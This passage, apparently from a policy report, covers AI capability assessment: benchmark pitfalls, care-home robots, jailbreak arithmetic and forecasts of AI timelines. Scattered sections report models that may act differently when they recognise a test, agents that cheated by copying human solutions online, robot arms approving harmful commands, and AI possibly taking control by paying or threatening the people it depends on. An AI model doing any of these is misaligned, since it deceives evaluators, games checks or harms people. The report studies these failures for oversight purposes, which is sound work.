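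A government can use the idea without settling this, by tracking how many people AI still depends on. Cotra guesses that the present AI population needs tens of millions. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI system might be able to keep going by paying or threatening them. Lee thinks thousands would be far too few, since the work is spread across the world. Nobody has done the detailed count that Cotra would like to see. She also thinks AI could plausibly take control while it still needs people for physical work, as human rulers always have, so this dependence is only a partial safeguard.

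### Ordinary robots in care homes

Robots can hurt people long before they are as capable as people. Rachman and colleagues at Google DeepMind imagine an understaffed care home in 2036 where robots make beds, carry coffee and run baths. They note that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time would be a technical feat, but at 10,000 movements a day it would still make 100 mistakes. Most would be harmless, such as dropping a sheet. The robot would need to be 99.99% reliable to make only one mistake a day. A shortage of carers gives homes a reason to buy the robots anyway, and if they do, the large gap between the robots' abilities and people's is part of the danger.

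Robots may also follow orders they should refuse. Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026) describes RoboHarm, a test in which three AI systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, controlled real robot arms and were told to do five hazardous tasks. The systems explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* summarises a separate study that tested models in everyday scenes, such as helping an older adult at home. Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm.

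Google reports better results for Gemini 4 Argon, with 99.5% resistance to jailbreaks, which are instructions that trick a model into doing something unsafe. But if each attempt had a 0.5% chance of working, someone who tried 200 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* recommends protections that work even when the AI is wrong, such as an emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. This is sound advice for a warehouse, but a care home robot that helps someone out of bed has to touch them, and if it walks on legs, cutting the power may drop it on top of them. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* argues that fixed limits worked for older robots because engineers could foresee most of the risks, and that newer robots also need checks that take account of the situation.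 Some fixed limits would still work well in a care home. For example, a tap that cannot run scalding water protects a resident who asks for a "nice and toasty" bath, even if the robot misinterprets the request.

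## Checking whether a score misstates capability

GPT-6 Astra has two scores on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both are correct, but a regulator who knew only one could badly misjudge how far the model is from the capability level that matters for policy. Other errors are harder to spot because only one score is published. They can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

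ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and plan a way to win. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of the games. The score depends on both whether the player wins and how many moves it takes, so a player can finish a game and still lose marks. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, so a score of 100% is far above typical human performance.

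The two harnesses differ in what they let the model remember. In July 2026, OpenAI looked into why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played so badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

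ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways on games outside the public set, at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous figures come from different effort levels, but the gap is large in every row. Someone who tested Astra only at low effort with the standard harness would have put it at 17.5%. The rise of more than 60 points in the bottom row is odd, because a model that does no private reasoning should have little to preserve. A better record of earlier moves probably explains much of the difference. Extra spending does not explain it, since the maximum-effort run cost less with the other harness (about $17,000) than with the standard one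 (about $26,000).

Astra's 99.9% score took both a better model and a better harness, so The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is half right. The harness made a big difference, but Astra reached 62.7% without the extra memory, while GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol also stayed far below 99.9% with similar memory settings, though on different games.

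ARC Prize publishes the 62.7% figure to compare models from different developers through the same minimal interface, and the 99.9% figure to show how well Astra plays with the memory features its developer built for it. The higher figure is nearly always the relevant one for a capability threshold, because people who want to misuse a model won't choose a harness that makes it forget its plans.

A model could do more with other software. In a third harness, Astra could run its own code, and for a maze game with guards it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so this result is weak evidence of how Astra compares with people. A regulator would still want to know the result, because an attacker can use tools too.

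### Weak elicitation, small budgets and unreleased models

Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model to perform as well as it can. When elicitation is weak, the model fails for reasons that have little to do with ability, such as a broken tool or a limit on how much text it may produce. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and text limits for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The same models then performed significantly better, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

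METR guards against misstated scores by first trying each model on a small set of practice tasks, where it chooses a harness and fixes spurious failures. It then runs the model on a separate, larger set and checks that the model had a big enough budget. Keeping the sets separate matters because tuning the harness on the real test could overstate the model's ability.

The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that much of the practical progress in 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, two commercial programming harnesses that METR did not test. METR now lists both among the harnesses it chooses from, so the objection probably applies more to the older points on its chart.

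Budgets can also distort comparisons between models. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese account of the mid-2026 round of the Remote Labor Index, reports that Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each freelance project, while the other models could spend $50. Fable 5 costs more per word, so the larger budget did not buy three times as much work, but it is hard to tell how much of its lead came from the budget. A tester can raise the budget in steps to check whether it limits the score. If the score is still rising at the last step, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

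Testing public models, however carefully, doesn't show what laboratories' unreleased models can do. For example, the OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was stronger than Astra. METR also warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, because METR skips some and takes weeks to test others. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, an internal model four months ahead of the company's public one would have about twice the time horizon shown on the chart. A regulator can learn how capable the internal model is only by getting access to it or requiring the company to report its results.

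### Leaked answers and faulty tests

A score can be too high because the test material was in the model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for this in which GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per problem to prompt another model to reproduce memorized material. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. For one task, Gemini did so from little more than the task's identification number.

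Memory also helped with problems that were close to impossible without it. One required a setting that the problem description did not mention, but GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's release notes that it existed. OpenAI counted 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 had solved, or 6% of the benchmark, so memory may have added up to six points to its score.

The remedy is to keep tasks private or write new ones. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) withholds 230 of its 240 projects. If a benchmark has both public and private tasks, a tester can also compare scores on the two sets, as METR did for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon.

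OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after finding that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Some of the automatic tests rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound tasks can contribute at most 70 points, so at least ten of the 80 points came from broken tasks, where a pass may mean very little.

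### Work that passes the tests but not a reviewer

Even when automatic tests are sound, they may check only part of what a user needs. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared whether code passed such tests with whether it was ready to use, on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. In 38% of attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the tests that the projects' programmers had written. METR reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand and found that none was ready to use.

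Four of the 15 had passed the automatic tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not do the main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of these four, compared with 1.3 hours to do the average task from scratch. So the agent had done useful work, but 38% overstates the share of jobs it finished.

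In several runs, the agent also cheated by finding the original human solution online. A copied answer looks the same as an honest one in the final score, so METR could identify these runs only by examining what the agent had done. It excluded them.

The study was small, and METR's own staff did the reviewing. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a stronger version. Four people who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pieces of code from five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed human code that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of it. METR therefore scaled the approval rates so that 68% counted as 100%. After this adjustment, automatic test scores were still 24 percentage points higher on average than the maintainers' scores, and the maintainers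 would have rejected about half of the code that passed the tests.

The newest model in that study came out in September 2025, so the difference may have changed. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can respond to comments and try again. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of satisfying a maintainer, and thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the problems. Weak elicitation can thus lower the same score that lenient marking raises.

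The right standard depends on the threshold. For software jobs, the maintainer's judgement is closer to what matters, because somebody has to look after the code for years. For cyberattack, the automatic test is often better, because an attacker needs code that works, even if it is badly documented.

### What a near-perfect score can show

OpenAI says on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model has saturated three benchmarks, including ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test on which it scored 100%. An honestly obtained score of 100% shows that the model can do everything in the test under the test's conditions, but not how much more it can do.

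Suppose a test contains hacking tasks that take an expert up to two days, and the threshold is at ten days. A model that passes everything may be able to handle tasks of three days or of thirty, so the test sets no upper limit on its ability. To show that the model is below the threshold, testers need ten-day tasks that it fails despite good elicitation. If it failed all of 29 independent attempts at such tasks, they could say with 95% confidence that it succeeds less than 10% of the time in that setup.

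A benchmark can also stop measuring progress well below 100%. OpenAI examined 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. That is 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge could not expect to score much above 84%. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but this apparent slowdown was at least partly because few fair problems were left to solve. An assessor who sees a plateau should have someone check the remaining failures before concluding that the models have stalled.

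### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better than it would elsewhere, or do worse at a dangerous task than it could. Dangerous abilities could then go unnoticed before release.

When a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use, the error is harder to correct than one caused by a small budget, because running the same test more often would repeat it. Testers can make their tests resemble ordinary use and compare the results with what the model does after release. A clear difference is a warning sign, but finding none does not prove that the model behaves the same way everywhere.

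### Whether skill at code carries over to office work

A score can be accurate and still mislead people who apply it to other kinds of work. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) argues that this is happening with office jobs. Lee compares programming and mathematics to walking, which robots can learn in simulation, and office work to handling objects, which is much harder to learn that way. Code and mathematics have exact rules, so what a model learns in a training environment also works outside it. Most office work involves other people, whom nobody knows how to simulate well. Lee therefore does not expect AI to cause massive disruption in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

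On the Remote Labor Index, where people judge AI's work on freelance projects such as design, video and architecture, the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months. This is strong evidence against the broadest version of the argument, which is that AI improves only where a program can check the answer.

It is much weaker evidence against what Lee says about people. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required human interaction, as well as kinds of work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. A real freelancer may first have to find out what the client wants, and then persuade the client that the result is good. The index leaves out much of what Lee considers impossible to simulate, so even a score of 100% would not show that AI could do it.

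In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) replies that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. His best example is a benchmark of realistic legal tasks. GPT-5.4 completed none of them in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Todd believes AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check. He may be right about drafting and analysis, but most of his examples also produce on-screen work that a person can mark, and they provide little evidence about negotiating or managing staff.

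Code also differs less sharply from other work than Lee suggests. Naam found that, at 80% success, OpenAI's agents improved much more slowly on the company's own research tasks between June and October than expected from benchmark trends. Much of that work involves code, so difficulty with people cannot fully explain the slower improvement.

A labour ministry should therefore expect AI to keep improving at self-contained commissions, but should be slower to assume the same about jobs that mostly involve dealing with people. It could test Lee's claim by giving agents vague briefs and real clients to question, then counting how often the clients would pay for the work. Lee would be wrong if those scores rose as fast as scores on the Remote Labor Index have.

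### Questions to ask of a reported score

- Which harness, budget and number of attempts produced it, and does it still rise when the budget does?
- Is this the developer's strongest model, or only the strongest one available to the public?
- Could the model have seen the tasks or answers in training, and how does it do on unpublished ones?
- Did anyone read through the runs to look for cheating?
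- Who or what marked the work, and would the person who has to use it agree?
- How many tasks are faulty, and are there sound ones at the level of the threshold that the model still fails?
- Does the model behave the same way in ordinary use?
- What did the testers leave out because it was hard to test, and does the threshold depend on it?

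## Putting the gap on a scale and estimating when it closes

Once an assessor trusts a score, they need a scale to state how far it is from the threshold. Officials can use levels described in words, comparisons with groups of people, the fraction of the way to human ability, or a unit such as hours of human work. Any of these can show which of two systems is ahead. Estimating when a system will reach the threshold is harder, because a trend line is of little use if a step near the top of the scale is ten times as hard as one lower down.

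### The OECD's nine indicators

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, designed a scale of AI performance for officials. More than 50 experts helped develop it over five years, and a beta version came out in 2025. It covers nine human abilities and describes five levels for each, from things AI mastered long ago (level 1) to everything a human can do (level 5). A system reaches a level only if it has most of the abilities described there and shows them consistently. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the best systems of November 2024.

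| Ability | Level | What held systems back |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Weak analytical reasoning, invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | Limited perception of people |
| Problem solving | 2 | Unreliable on problems stated in ordinary language |
| Creativity | 3 | Language models stayed close to their training data |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Trouble judging their own knowledge |
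| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | No learning from experience after training |
| Vision | 3 | Large changes in lighting or in the target object |
| Manipulation | 2 | Clutter, changing surroundings, objects of varying size and weight |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Tasks with many steps, reliable work with people |

At level 2 for manipulation, a robot can handle objects of various shapes, including fairly soft ones, in a controlled setting with no time limit. The OECD's typical example is a factory arm. At level 3, it can also handle moderate clutter, changing surroundings, and objects of varying size and weight. For robotic intelligence, which concerns how a robot deals with tasks and surroundings as a whole, a level 2 robot can do short, simple tasks in a partly familiar place where little moves. The OECD puts delivery robots at this level. A level 3 robot can reliably carry out multi-step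 tasks and collaborate with people.

Every rating is a 2 or a 3 because the experts put the steps AI had already taken at the bottom of each scale and the remaining ones at the top, which placed current systems near the middle. The one-level difference between language (3) and manipulation (2) therefore doesn't measure how far robots are behind. The OECD admits that the scales don't fully agree with one another. Critical thinking appears at level 5 of the language scale, but models start to evaluate knowledge critically at level 3 of the metacognition scale.

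The indicators are better at showing which ability AI and robots still lack for a job. If a job requires level 3 in language and level 4 in manipulation, better chatbots will not close the gap in manipulation.

The ratings are also two years old and are based on GPT-4o and a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The 2 for problem solving is hard to defend now that AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. The 3 for knowledge, learning and memory may still be right, because GPT-6 Astra reportedly still forgets what it learns when a session ends.

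Figure's robots did chores in 30 unfamiliar homes, which goes beyond the controlled settings of level 2. But they succeeded in only 56% of trials, so under the OECD's rule they might still be rated 2. Warehouse arms that pick varied items with over 99% reliability are stronger candidates for level 3. On a scale with only five levels, a system can improve for years without its rating changing.

### Human groups on Epoch AI's scale

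Most people find a "domain expert" easier to picture than a level 3. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab therefore placed groups of people on the scale that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. The paper estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. The Lab collected people's scores on the same benchmarks and entered each group as if it were another model.

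| Group | Position | When the best models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet (GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, was at 2.81) |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Projected for October 2027 |

Some of these positions are based on very few people. The top performers are a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the best player on GeoBench, a test of guessing where a picture was taken. One of the scores for skilled generalists comes from a single doctoral student. Another score for skilled generalists is 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing. The test's makers had kept questions that most non-experts got wrong, which partly explains the low score.

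A more serious problem is that the groups come out in the expected order only because the Lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks. With all 38 included, the average human ranks above the domain expert. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people and used to be hard for AI, while the experts had taken difficult science tests. Removing the common-sense tests gives a sensible ranking but also removes much of the evidence of what people do better than AI. So "expert level" on this scale means expert level on technical questions with definite answers. Hong found that even the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index did not meet its standard for an employee.

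The Lab got its October 2027 date, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028, by drawing a straight line through the three best models at each point in time. Rising from GPT-5's 2.81 in August 2025 to 4.53 in October 2027 would require a gain of about 0.8 points a year. At that rate, if the true position of top performers were half a point higher, the date would be seven or eight months later. A ten-month interval therefore looks too narrow for a target based on two people.

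The estimated date for mathematics was probably too late. The Lab named FrontierMath as one of the hardest tests in its data. Teams of specialists and strong undergraduates had collectively solved 35% of a set of FrontierMath problems in four and a half hours. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on the test's hardest tier.

### Hanson's method

An older approach does without benchmarks. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, proposed in 2012 to ask people with 20 years' experience in a branch of AI how much of the distance to human ability it had covered in that time. Robin Hanson is an economist who had worked as an AI researcher until 1993. If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in *n* years and continues at the same speed, the time left is

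*n* × (1 − *f*) / *f*

Hanson's own estimate was 5% to 10%, which leaves 380 to 180 years. He kept collecting answers at conferences and private meetings until 2017.

| Field | Expert and year | Progress in 20 years | Years left at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
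| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 180 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | 380 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculated a median of 372 years from 2020, or the year 2392, for all of Hanson's answers. The same calculation with a larger 2016 survey gave 36 years.

Much of the difference came from whom the surveys asked. In the 2016 survey, answers from researchers with less than ten years in their field implied 24 more years, while answers from the eight with at least 20 years implied 142. We would expect this if progress had sped up. Suppose a field covered 2% of the distance in one decade and 8% in the next. Someone who worked through both decades would calculate 180 more years, while someone who arrived for the second would calculate about 112.

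The method has almost certainly failed for language. Kautz's answer implied human-level language around 2196, but GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing on Hendrycks and colleagues' test in 2025. It's too early to be sure about robotics, since no robot has hands as good as a person's. Still, the method's estimate of nearly 2,000 more years for grasping is hard to believe when robots can already fold towels in strangers' homes.

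The formula leaves out acceleration, even though Hanson asked about it and both Kautz and Dollar had noticed some. If the distance covered doubled every five years, a field at 5% would reach human level in about 22 years instead of 380. But a formula that included acceleration would not have corrected every estimate, because five of the nine experts who gave AI Impacts usable answers about speed had seen none. Neural networks trained on far more data then replaced many of the methods these experts had spent their careers on, so the earlier speed was no longer a good guide to future progress.

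Hanson was right that people misjudge this kind of distance. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that we discover the full size of some problems only as we solve parts of them, so the goal turns out to be farther away as AI advances. If so, an expert's estimate of "10%" would be too high, and the method would be too optimistic.

In a piece for TheBlaze, Hanson put his median for human-level AI at about 2150, partly because AI earned a tiny share of what the economy pays for work and that share was rising very slowly. The share is still small, but it is no longer rising slowly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode from July, Wiblin expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a rate of over $200 billion a year by December, which is less than 0.2% of world output. Their combined revenue had been growing at an annual rate of 700%.

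### From a time horizon to a date

A time horizon is easier to turn into a date, because METR has measurements for models going back to 2019. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, the wait is

months = *D* × log₂(target / present horizon)

The table uses two starting points. The first is 16 hours, the longest horizon METR could measure reliably in spring 2026. The second is about a working week, or 40 hours, the length of tasks that Faisal says GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can finish. The doubling times are METR's recent 3.6 months and its original seven months.

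| Target | From 16 hours, 3.6-month doubling | From 16 hours, 7-month doubling | From 40 hours, 3.6-month doubling | From 40 hours, 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | 12 months | 24 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 25 months | 49 months | 20 months | 40 months |

The two starting points are 16 hours in April and 40 hours in September. At the faster pace, models would reach a work month around April 2027 and a work year around May 2028 from either starting point. At the slower pace, they would reach a work month between November 2027 and April 2028, and a work year around the beginning of 2030.

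The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumed pace, which varies with the models the trend line is fitted to. In January 2026, METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 for those since 2023 and 89 for those since 2024. At those rates, going from 40 hours to a work year would take about 36, 24 or 16 months. The recent models are more relevant, but there are fewer of them, and their rapid improvement may not last. For instance, developers have greatly increased the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, and can't keep multiplying it at that rate for long.

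The data can't show when growth will slow down. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. METR doesn't estimate an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential and tiny changes in the data would shift the estimated ceiling enormously.

Errors in the starting horizon matter less, unless they are very large. An error of a factor of 2.3, which ErnestScribbler found possible, would shift the estimated date by only about four months at the faster pace. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds about nine months. Wiblin points out that someone who already knows the software might do some of METR's tasks in a tenth of the time a newcomer needs. If that were true of every task, matching such a person would take another year.

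Take Sarma and colleagues' software milestone, read as a three-week project of 120 hours. From Astra's 40 hours, the four combinations of success rate and pace give:

- 50% success, 3.6-month doubling: February 2027
- 50% success, 7-month doubling: August 2027
- 80% success, 3.6-month doubling: November 2027
- 80% success, 7-month doubling: January 2029

These dates all start from the same measurement but span nearly two years. An official who asks for a single date will get one of them and probably won't be told which one.

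All four also assume tasks like METR's. On OpenAI's own, messier research tasks, Faisal puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes. Reaching a work month from there would take more than nine doublings, or 33 months at the faster pace and 65 at the slower. Even 33 months may be too short, because Naam found slower growth inside OpenAI.

The scale becomes doubtful for very long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, argues that long projects are usually collections of shorter ones. A team can easily divide up a month's work, even though five people can't split the debugging of one failing test. If agents can do 80-hour tasks and manage one another, they might make steady progress on projects of any size. The horizon could then jump from weeks to years without going through the several further doublings in the table. Cotra doubts that this will work fully, because splitting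 up a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

One comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests that METR could have good evidence of how much AI speeds up research and still not know whether a model's time horizon exceeds 200 hours. For thresholds of a work month or more, a regulator should therefore give agents some real projects of that length and see whether they finish.

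### From the Remote Labor Index to a date

The Remote Labor Index compares AI's work on freelance projects with a professional's. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. At that average exponential rate, it would pass 100% in a little over four months. Because a score can't exceed 100%, estimating when the gap closes needs a different calculation.

One way round this is to use the odds, meaning successes divided by failures. The odds rose from about 1 to 39 to about 7 to 10, and they can go on rising for ever while the percentage stays below 100. If the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line, then for a success rate *p*

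log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

which gives −3.66 for 2.5%, −0.35 for 41.3% and 2.20 for 90%. The first 3.31 took 13 months, so the remaining 2.55 would take

13 × 2.55 / 3.31 ≈ 10 months

and the index would reach 90% in about September 2027. A straight line through the percentages themselves would take 16 months. Two points can't show which line is right.

One further score fits the log-odds line. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, scored 15.8%, and the line gives about 16% for that month. This is some support for the line, but Fable 5 had a larger budget than its rivals.

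Changes in the harness could also have made progress look faster than it was. If the best agent of October 2025 would have scored 5% instead of 2.5% with a better harness, the estimated remaining wait would be about 13 months. The margin of error on the latest score alone gives a range of eight to twelve months.

Models also master the hardest projects last, and these may be hard for a different reason from the ones already mastered. If one project in eight required a skill that models don't learn in the meantime, such as transcribing music accurately by ear, the score would stop at 87.5%, even though the line would continue to 90%.

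The right target may not be 90%, either. The score counts how often judges find the AI's work at least as good as the original freelancer's, and a second freelancer of equal skill would often lose that comparison. If a second freelancer would score 65%, AI would match that in about four months. The Center for AI Safety could measure a human score to use as the target by paying other freelancers to redo some of the projects.

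### Why robots have no comparable trend

METR can draw a trend because it gives old and new models the same tasks. When it enlarged its task set in January, it ran or re-estimated 14 models on the new version. Robots are much harder to retest because a laboratory would need the old machine in working order, the old software and the same rooms.

Companies instead publish results on tasks they chose themselves. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 52% of the time on Holson's challenges, and about nine months later Figure's succeeded 56% of the time in homes. The four-point difference doesn't measure the pace of progress, because the tasks, robots and rules were all different. Figure's lower score of 8% doesn't measure it either, because it came from a second version of the model and not from an earlier year. The OECD's robot ratings and Epoch AI's 14-task table each cover a single point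 in time.

Even a second trial would leave the date very uncertain. Suppose Figure repeated its test after six months, in new homes and under the same rules, and its robots succeeded 70% of the time. A straight line through the log-odds of the two results would reach 99% about three and a half years after the first trial. If the robots succeeded 80% of the time, it would take less than two years. Each result also has a margin of error of at least five percentage points, so one repeat could easily mislead. Any date for household robots is currently somebody's judgement, so a labour ministry that wants one based on measurements should pay for the same independent test every six months.

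### How earlier forecasts have done

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

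Her first forecast has been more accurate than she feared. Astra's time horizon of a working week is near the top of her original range and well below her revised guess. METR may yet measure a stronger model, but she seems to have revised her forecast too much in response to one surprising result in February, which was also noisy, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

In the same March post, she gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Less than a month remains, and METR has found that AI at Anthropic still cannot do major work on the central parts of training without human help.

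*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes the opposite surprise. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have produced an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later, so someone who had given up on the faster forecast in August would soon have had to reconsider.

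Wiblin describes a similar swing in opinion. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade. Two months later he was comparing them to a powerful alien tool. By the time Wiblin released a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened, the mood had reversed. Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index had kept rising at about the same rate since late 2024, so people were reacting more to the latest products than to the trend.

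The boldest scenarios have been less accurate about real work. Naam compared *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's time horizons were 111 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 114 times as long as those in Google's. Part of the difference comes from comparing benchmark tasks with messier ones, but the difference is too large to ignore.

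In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for human-level AI changed little between 2016 and 2022, from 2056 to 2060, then dropped to 2047 in 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that the median for full automation of labour fell even further between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2164 to 2116. They add that asking about the same event in different words can change the answer by ten to 15 years. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected wait for AGI shrank from 50 years to five, even for a version of the question that includes robotics.

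All three surveys asked about events that haven't happened yet, so nobody knows yet how accurate they were. But a median that moves 13 years in one year is not a firm basis for a plan. Recent changes have mostly been towards earlier dates. If forecasters were using their information well, they would have corrected for that by now, and the next change would be as likely to be towards a later date.

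### Current forecasts and what they predict

On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). The table lists these with the other forecasts.

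| Forecaster | Made in | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | November 2026 | An agent can do the kinds of cognitive things people typically can | 65% chance before 2028 |
| General-Purpose AI Policy Lab | 2026 | Models match top performers on technical benchmarks | October 2027 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | A system has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
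| AI researchers, median | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, median | 2023 | Machines fully automate labour | 2116 |
| Hanson | Undated | Human-level AI | About 2150 |

Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts are compatible because Hassabis has a stricter standard for AGI. He has proposed testing whether a system that learned only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hardly any human could pass that test, while Legg requires only what people can typically do. Both men can see unreleased models, so their views deserve more weight than an outsider's guess, but they also help run the same company, which benefits when people believe AGI is close.

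The software trend only partly supports Legg's date. At the faster pace, models would handle a month-long software project well before 2028. But a typical person also remembers last week's conversation, and there is no trend line for that ability. If long-term memory or some other weak ability doesn't improve, Legg's date could prove too early even if software agents are doing a year's work at a time by then.

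Other forecasters have moved towards earlier dates since METR's report on Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now considers it much more likely that AI will soon automate all of AI research, because AI was better at it than he had realised and improving faster. He considers it only moderately more likely that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, since a shortage of computing power could still slow it. Cotra thinks the report points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers have projected. If either is right, the doubling times behind the dates above are too long, because those calculations assume a constant pace.

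Forecasts range from 2027 to 2150 partly because they use different definitions, but Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data. A ministry can at least discard forecasts about capabilities other than the one it is concerned with. Legg's 65%, for example, is for an agent without a body, so it can't be used to estimate when a robot will be able to look after someone in a care home.

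## Deciding when the evidence does not settle the matter

Governments and companies often have to decide while test results are still inconclusive. Their decision then depends on where they place the burden of proof. Under one rule, they act only once someone has shown that a system has crossed the threshold. Under the other, they act unless someone has shown with stated confidence that the system is still below it. The two rules lead to the same decision when a system is far from the threshold, but can lead to opposite decisions when it is close.

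### One test result under two rules

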